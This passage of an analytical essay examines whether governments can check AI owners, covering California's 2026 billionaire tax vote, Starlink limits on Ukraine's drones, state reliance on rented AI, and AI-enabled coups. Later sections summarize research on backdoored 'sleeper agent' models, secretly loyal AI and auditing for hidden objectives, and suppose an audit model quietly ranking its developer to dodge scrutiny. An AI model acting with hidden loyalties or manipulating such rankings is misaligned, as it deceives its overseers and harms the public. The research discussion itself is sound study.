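The tax would have covered anyone living in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. The union had announced its plan the previous autumn, so residents could still leave before the cutoff. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, began cutting their ties with the state in anticipation of the tax. This fits Przeworski and Wallerstein's prediction about expected taxes, except that the owners moved instead of cutting investment.

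Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said he would stay for eight years. He made a deal with the company to help him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake. A founder may worry more about losing votes in his company than about losing 5% of his money.

Governor Gavin Newsom was among the first to oppose the tax. He argued that rich people would leave and the state would lose the income tax they pay every year, on which its budget relies heavily. He supports a national minimum tax instead, which nobody could avoid by leaving California. In June the union offered to reduce the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed.

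The objection depends on how much income tax the state would lose. If the tax raised $50 billion and departures cost the state $1 billion a year, the losses would take 50 years to equal the gain, or ten years at $5 billion a year. Some of those losses might have occurred anyway, because Brin and Page reacted before anyone had voted. For anyone still resident on 1 January, the main reason to leave was the fear of another tax. The union could not remove that fear, and after the vote it promised to try again in 2028.

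Opponents also put two measures of their own on the ballot. Proposition 41 would have stopped the state from collecting taxes that, like Proposition 40, were designed to avoid a 1970s spending limit. Proposition 42 banned new taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property, along with retroactive taxes. If voters approved conflicting measures, the one with the most votes would prevail, so the billionaire tax could have won a majority without taking effect.

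### What owners spent

Reports of the money in the campaign differ because they count different things. The amounts below overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about $425 million | All donations for and against Propositions 40, 41 and 42 by Election Day | Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax ballot measure trails; California voters reject voter ID* (2026) |
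| $378.4 million | Wealthy opponents' donations against the tax | Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* |
| more than $333 million | Money raised by Building a Better California, the committee Brin founded | ABC News |
| $102 million | Brin's donations to that committee | Jefferson Public Radio |
| $33.5 million | Money raised by the campaign for the tax | Jefferson Public Radio |

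Opponents therefore had ten or eleven times as much money as supporters, but they spent little compared with what they stood to lose. Even if the tax had raised only $50 billion, their $378 million would have been less than 1% of that. An owner with $100 billion of taxable wealth would have owed $5 billion, so a donation of $102 million would have paid for itself if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by slightly more than two percentage points. The union's members had no comparable incentive to give, because any benefits would have been spread across millions of patients.

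The Associated Press declared the tax defeated on 9 November, by 52.8% to 47.2%. Voters also rejected Proposition 41, but they approved Proposition 42 with 51.3%. Walters notes in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* that this puts the ban on wealth taxes into the state constitution. California's owners are now better protected than before the union challenged them, because legislators cannot remove the ban and supporters of a wealth tax must persuade voters to repeal it. The ban on taxing intellectual property could also protect the AI models themselves.

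### Taxes on high incomes

Voters were much more supportive of taxes on high incomes. Nearly 59% of California voters chose to make permanent a temporary income tax increase on people earning more than roughly $360,000. Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's adopted a graduated income tax with an 8.4% rate above that level, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also approved new taxes on people with incomes above $1 million.

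These taxes apply to the high salaries of AI engineers and, in states that tax capital gains as income, to owners' gains from selling shares. California could therefore collect a great deal of revenue if Anthropic's employees sell shares after the company's November listing. But the founder in the earlier example, who has $100 billion in shares and no taxable income, would owe none of these taxes. Voters approved these taxes on high incomes, but California's voters also prohibited new taxes on most of what rich people own.

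### Whether money decided the vote

There is good evidence that the campaign changed people's minds. Hwang, Yu and Kuang report in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* that support for the tax fell by six points in the two months before the vote, turning a narrow lead into a defeat. In a poll just before the election, 45% of voters wanted to tax billionaires more to pay for public services, and 35% thought it more important to keep billionaires in the state. About 53% then voted against the tax, so many of them probably doubted this particular tax rather than objecting to taxing billionaires in general.

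Campaign spending could have created such doubts. John Matsusaka, an economist at the University of Southern California, said before the election that spending does not change people's views on core issues such as abortion but can exploit uncertainty. Voters had much to be uncertain about, because the tax was new and there were two competing measures. Opponents ran advertisements claiming that legislators could come after ordinary people's savings, although Proposition 40 applied only to billionaires.

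The main alternative explanation for the defeat is that Democrats disagreed about the tax. The state party and the California labour federation supported it. Newsom, the largest teachers' union and Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, opposed it. In Riquelmy's *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures*, the political scientist James Adams doubts that advertising caused the defeat and blames these mixed signals from the party. Thad Kousser, another political scientist, thinks the union behind the tax made a mistake by reserving almost all the money for healthcare. Schools would have received little of it, yet they stood to lose funding if billionaires left. The income tax increase had no such opposition among Democrats.

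The union's president, Dave Regan, replies that polls showed 60% to 70% of Democratic voters supporting the tax, so the division was mainly among leaders. This is a fair point, but voters who are unsure about a complicated tax often follow leaders they trust.

These explanations cannot be completely separated, because the owners' money helped publicize the objections that Newsom and the teachers were making. Either could have decided the result, since the tax would have won a majority if about one voter in 35 had switched sides. Money was not enough by itself, because the committee that Brin founded also funded Proposition 41, which failed. Owners spent far less on the income tax contests in Washington and Colorado, so those results do not show that an income tax would have survived a campaign like the one in California.

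Newsom and the billionaires probably helped each other. Newsom had reason to oppose the tax even without donations, because his state's budget depends on the people the tax would have applied to, as Lindblom's argument predicts. His opposition made the billionaires' case more credible to Democrats, and their money ensured that voters heard it. Brin's departure also made the warning about an exodus easier to believe.

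How much this counts against the counterweight claim depends on why people voted as they did. If they decided that the tax was not worth the risk of losing revenue, then citizens controlled the taxing power and chose not to use it. If they misunderstood the tax because its targets could pay for ten times as much campaigning, then the owners used their wealth to weaken the power meant to restrain them. The poll and the misleading advertisements suggest that the second explanation is at least partly true.

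Congress could still tax wealth, since California's ban does not bind it. Advocates also plan to seek higher taxes on the rich in about half a dozen other states next year. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments adopted the income tax and other major innovations in response to large economic changes, sometimes late. A delay would be more harmful this time if AI owners become much richer, because they could then spend far more than $378 million opposing the next proposal.

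## When the army and the tax office depend on AI companies

Most of the rulers who moved against owners in the earlier cases relied on state-employed soldiers and tax inspectors. The East India Company had its own, and Parliament needed almost a century to take them over. In Weber's account, the modern state began when monarchs took weapons and files out of private hands. An army that controls its drones through a private network, or a tax office that picks its audits with a rented model, partly reverses this, because officials again cannot work without something a private owner controls. That should help AI owners resist the state. But AI can also replace soldiers and clerks who might have refused a ruler's orders, and whoever commands the AI would then be stronger against everyone else, including the owners.

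### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, a satellite internet service rather than an AI system, is the clearest case so far of an army depending on software that a private owner controls. It belongs to SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, also controls the AI company xAI. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals from SpaceX and donors such as Poland, the United States and Germany. Its army uses them to fly drones, aim artillery and keep units in contact. Ukraine holds the terminals, but SpaceX runs the satellites and the software that determines where a terminal can connect and how fast it can move while connected.

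In late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the Kherson region, Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage there and in other areas Russia had seized. *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, a Reuters investigation carried by Mint, cites three people who knew of the order and thought Musk feared that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. Staff disabled at least a hundred terminals, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but named no error. Musk says he also refused a request to provide coverage in Crimea for an attack on Russian warships.

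Some senior American officials shared Musk's fear of escalation. But governments normally make such decisions, and when Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic, they got few explanations.

SpaceX's control has also helped Ukraine. In early 2026 Russian forces began fitting Starlink terminals to their own drones in large numbers. Ukraine's defence ministry asked Musk for help, and within a week any terminal in Ukraine moving faster than 72 km/h lost its connection, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek summary of Ukrainian reporting. Ukraine's faster drones relied on Starshield, a government version of the service that uses the same satellites.

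On 14 October 2026, Starshield began to disconnect terminals moving faster than about 160 km/h. Ukrainian units lost drones worth millions of dollars, and their interceptors struggled to catch Russian attack drones. Days earlier, Trump and Musk had criticized Ukraine for attacking Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterm elections.

Musk wrote that the American military and ultimately the president decide any such limits. Three officials gave Reuters a similar account, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. But a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, cites officials and others who said Musk gave the order. One of them claimed Musk had discussed it with Trump beforehand. Hegseth denied issuing any directive,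 and Trump said he would like to find out who was responsible. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said access to Starlink was a matter for Musk and SpaceX, according to ČT24's *Zpomalit Ukrajině Starlink nařídil Musk, píše WSJ*.

Service returned after about a week. Musk then said SpaceX had closed a "loophole" that let Ukraine use Starlink for offensive strikes, and repeated that the government controlled Starshield. Musk's account is hard to reconcile with that of a Ukrainian soldier, who said that on the first night his ordinary Starlink worked and Starshield did not.

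The limits came back in November. SpaceX denied changing anything, according to РБК-Україна's *Перебої Starshield можуть завадити Україні стримувати наступ РФ і проводити контратаки*, and by the end of the month the speed cap remained only over occupied territory. Ukrainian officials say SpaceX blamed a technical issue, Vivdych (2026) reports in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*. On 2 December Rubio gave a different explanation, saying that Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were unfinished (Militarnyi, *Rubio*, 2026). But in November a senior Ukrainian diplomat had said that Ukraine's existing Starshield contract with the American government would expire in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026).

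Soldiers lost their drones regardless of who gave the order, but who gave it matters a great deal for American voters. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress set out the two possibilities. Either Musk acted alone, and a contractor made life-and-death decisions about a service the government had bought, or the president gave the order, cutting off an ally's communications and letting a company take the blame. Voters cannot hold either side to account as long as each can blame the other. Both sides may have wanted to keep responsibility unclear. The Wall Street Journal's sources said SpaceX called the White House during the uproar to agree on a common story.

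### How governments responded

Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, threatened to block money for systems "that the government will not fully control". Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, explains that Congress could withhold funds until SpaceX meets certain conditions, but had not done so by late November. 444.hu's *Elzárhatják a demokraták a SpaceX pénzcsapját* (2026), citing CNN, reports that SpaceX has billions of dollars to lose, but that the United States relies on the company's systems for its defence and cannot replace them. Musk used this dependence during a quarrel with Trump in 2025, when he threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat.

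European governments are paying for alternatives to Starlink but will lack the capacity to replace it for several years. The European Union has expanded its planned IRIS² network from 282 to 348 satellites, but the first launches are scheduled for 2029, according to International Business Times' *Musk's Starlink Admission Sparks Global Race for Independent Satellite Networks*. Poland, which pays about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service, is putting €656 million into IRIS². The main existing competitor, OneWeb, has about 600 satellites, while Starlink has more than 10,000. Proto Thema's *Αγωνία στην Ουκρανία μετά την επίθεση Μασκ για το Starlink*, which summarizes a BBC analysis, reports that Ukraine cannot use the EU's shared satellite service to control drones.

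### What governments rent from AI companies

*Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country* (Alpert, 2026) contrasts Starlink with a twentieth-century warplane, which belonged to the country that bought it. Networked weapons are more like a subscription. An AI model that runs on its developer's computers is also like a subscription, but if a copy is installed on military machines, as Claude was, the developer can't switch it off.

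American agencies now widely use both data-analysis software and AI models from private companies. In 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, with the data-analysis company Palantir. That December the Pentagon opened a website, GenAI.mil, that offered Google's Gemini models to about 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. Taxpayers benefit from such low prices, but an office that has spent a year organizing its work around one product will find it harder to refuse the next contract.

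Tax offices could gain a lot from AI. In 2023 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used it to help choose 75 of the country's largest partnerships for audit, with assets averaging more than $10 billion each. Inspectors had struggled to audit businesses of this size. By May 2025 the agency had lost a quarter of its staff, about 26,000 people, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI could help keep revenue up.

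Renting an AI model from a company that the tax agency also taxes could create a conflict of interest. For example, a model might rank 10,000 companies by how likely they are to have underpaid, and inspectors might audit the top 100. If the model's developer belonged in 95th place but the model put it in 105th, the developer would escape the audit, and inspectors would probably not notice. No one has shown that a company has manipulated a ranking this way, but a tax office with fewer experienced inspectors would be less likely to catch it.

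Most of the computers that train such models are also privately owned. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) analyzes data on 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the data in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The largest government machine in the data, El Capitan in California, had less than a quarter of the power of xAI's Colossus. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's total and probably miss secret military systems, so the exact shares are uncertain.

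Governments have since announced larger machines. In October 2025 the US Energy Department said that Nvidia and Oracle would help it build one with 100,000 advanced chips, which are newer than those in Colossus but half as many as it already had. A government needs far less computing power to run a finished model than to train one that competes with the best. The private share of computing power is therefore a better indicator of who will develop the next model than of who could keep an existing one running in an emergency.

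### Coups with few accomplices

Rulers have so far needed other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law within hours. The court that removed him from office partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. Their argument has three premises:

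1. Seizing power has required the cooperation of many people, and some of them refuse.
2. Advanced AI will be able to do these people's work, including fighting, planning and hacking.
3. A few people may control that AI, because it is openly loyal to them, because they have secretly trained it to serve them, or because nobody else has access to systems as capable.

So a few people could seize power without anyone else's consent. A plot with fewer accomplices might be much easier to keep secret. If each accomplice independently had a 1% chance of exposing the plot, one that needed 1,000 people would have about one chance in 23,000 of staying secret, while one that needed 20 would have an 82% chance.

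The plotters could be officials or AI owners. An owner would most likely train a model to be secretly loyal to him before the army bought it. There is some evidence that this is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a model that helps one man take over a country would need to act on its loyalty in situations nobody had planned for, which is much harder to train than a response to a date.

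The best objection is that armies will still consist mostly of people for a long time, and those people could defeat a small automated force. Davidson and his co-authors reply that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other units stood aside. That is true, but those units often stood aside because they sympathized with the plotters or expected them to win, and they might not stand aside for a technology executive with robots. The objection will weaken as armies automate. Whether the third premise holds also depends on what armies choose to do. An army could train every copy of a model to refuse illegal orders, and unlike soldiers, the copies could not be bribed with money or frightened for their families.

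### States that no longer need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose their influence even if nobody sets out to take it. They reason that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that competition will push both to replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better. Citizens would still have votes and legal rights, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to weaken too, as AI increasingly shapes public opinion and drafts laws that few people understand. Companies that no longer needed workers could also lobby for policies that ignored workers' interests. Grey and Segerie count permanent disempowerment as an existential risk because humanity could not learn from the mistake and try again.

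Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that governments neglect people they do not need. Most no longer work and hardly any could fight, yet Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older Americans, account for about a third of federal spending, largely because older people vote. If votes are enough to protect people who produce little, they might protect everyone after automation.

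However, working voters also support pensions because they expect to retire. And votes protect people only while officials accept election results. A president who wanted to cancel an election today would need soldiers and clerks to cooperate. If AI could replace them, as Davidson and his co-authors expect, votes would protect pensioners much less.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares AI with oil income, which lets the rulers of rentier states depend less on taxing their people. It argues that governments and companies invest in people because people produce a return, and that once AI produces a better return, powerful institutions will lose their reason to keep people educated, healthy and content.

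For example, a government might spend $200,000 on a child's education. If the child goes on to earn $2 million over a lifetime and pays a quarter of it in tax, the government receives $500,000, which is $300,000 more than it spent. If AI reduces those earnings to $400,000, the government receives $100,000, half of what it spent, so a ruler who wanted only revenue would close the school.

The strongest objection to the argument is that voters who want their children educated would keep the school open anyway. Drago and Laine accept democratic Norway as an exception to the oil curse, and the evidence for that curse is disputed. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread these tools widely. That would preserve citizens' leverage, but a company that can sell a replacement for a worker has little reason to sell a tool that only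 assists one.

### Weaker against owners or stronger against everyone

Whether AI strengthens a government against AI owners depends largely on who can stop the system. A president might order a tax office that uses AI in place of clerks to freeze an AI company's bank accounts. If the system runs on that company's servers, the company can delay or block the order. Running it on the government's own computers prevents this, but with no clerks to object, the president could also freeze a newspaper's accounts.

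| Who or what does the work | Who can refuse or stop it | Whose cooperation a ruler needs |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and inspectors | Each of them, at some personal risk | Thousands of people |
| A model on the company's computers | The company and the officials in charge | The owner and a few officials |
| The company's model on state computers | The officials in charge | A few officials, and the company for new versions |
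| The state's own model | The officials in charge | A few officials and engineers |

A government that moves from the second row to the fourth becomes independent of AI owners, but each step leaves fewer people who can refuse an order. The move improves capacity but weakens accountability, two of the four conditions for the counterweight claim. Citizens are not much better off in the second row, because the owner who can refuse a president does not answer to them either.

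### What governments still control

Data centres, power lines and launch sites are on a state's territory, where police can reach them. SpaceX also needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies. The American government could stop SpaceX or an AI company very quickly. But stopping a company is much easier than running it, and an agency that depends on a data centre will lose its own service when police cut the power. Most governments cannot even stop these companies, since about 75% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies in both countries also want chips made mainly in Taiwan.

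Competition gives governments another way to escape dependence. The Pentagon found several other suppliers after its dispute with Anthropic, while Ukraine has no comparable choice of satellite networks. But competition helps a government get what it wants even when citizens don't want it. If one company refuses to help monitor the public, officials can buy from another.

Governments can also run freely available models on their own machines. These models are often some months behind the best private ones, which matters little for processing tax returns but could matter a great deal in a war against an enemy with better AI.

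### Proposed safeguards

Publicly owned computers could keep essential services running if a company withdrew, but they would not protect citizens from the officials who control them. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend giving several bodies access to the most capable systems, so that no single group has an advantage. For example, a legislature's auditors could use a comparable model to check how the tax office picks its targets. This would help only if the auditors could see the tax office's data and a court would enforce their findings.

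Buying from several suppliers reduces the harm any one owner can do. If two suppliers each had an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of both failing that year would be 0.25%. But if both rented computers from the same cloud company, a failure there would stop both. Contracts could also forbid suppliers to change a service without official consent. But the government was already supposed to control Starshield, and that did not prevent the October restrictions or settle who had ordered them.

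*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that companies run by AI sign each action with a secure digital certificate that identifies the company and, through it, its human owners. An army could use something similar to record who authorized each command. The record would identify a president who gave an illegal order, but it would not stop him.

Some rules and proposals address whom military AI should obey. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This reduces the risk of accidents more than the risk of a coup, since one disloyal commander can supply the human judgment. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) goes further and proposes that AI agents should refuse illegal orders. But South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol claimed that his 2024 martial law order was lawful, so someone would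 have to decide how a model should judge such claims. If the company decides, its owner gains a veto over the army, but if the defence ministry decides, the minister can change the rules before giving an illegal order.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would divide such authority among several institutions. They treat some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside the people, the state and companies, and want each to check the others. Dividing authority makes sense, but treating AI as a separate power could make it easier for people to avoid responsibility. In the Starshield dispute, Congress needed to know which person had given the order. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also say their proposals assume a liberal democracy, so the proposals offer little help once a ruler has escaped democratic limits.

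All these rules require some way to check that a model follows them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A government that rents its AI would usually have only the fourth team's level of access unless its contract gave inspectors more.
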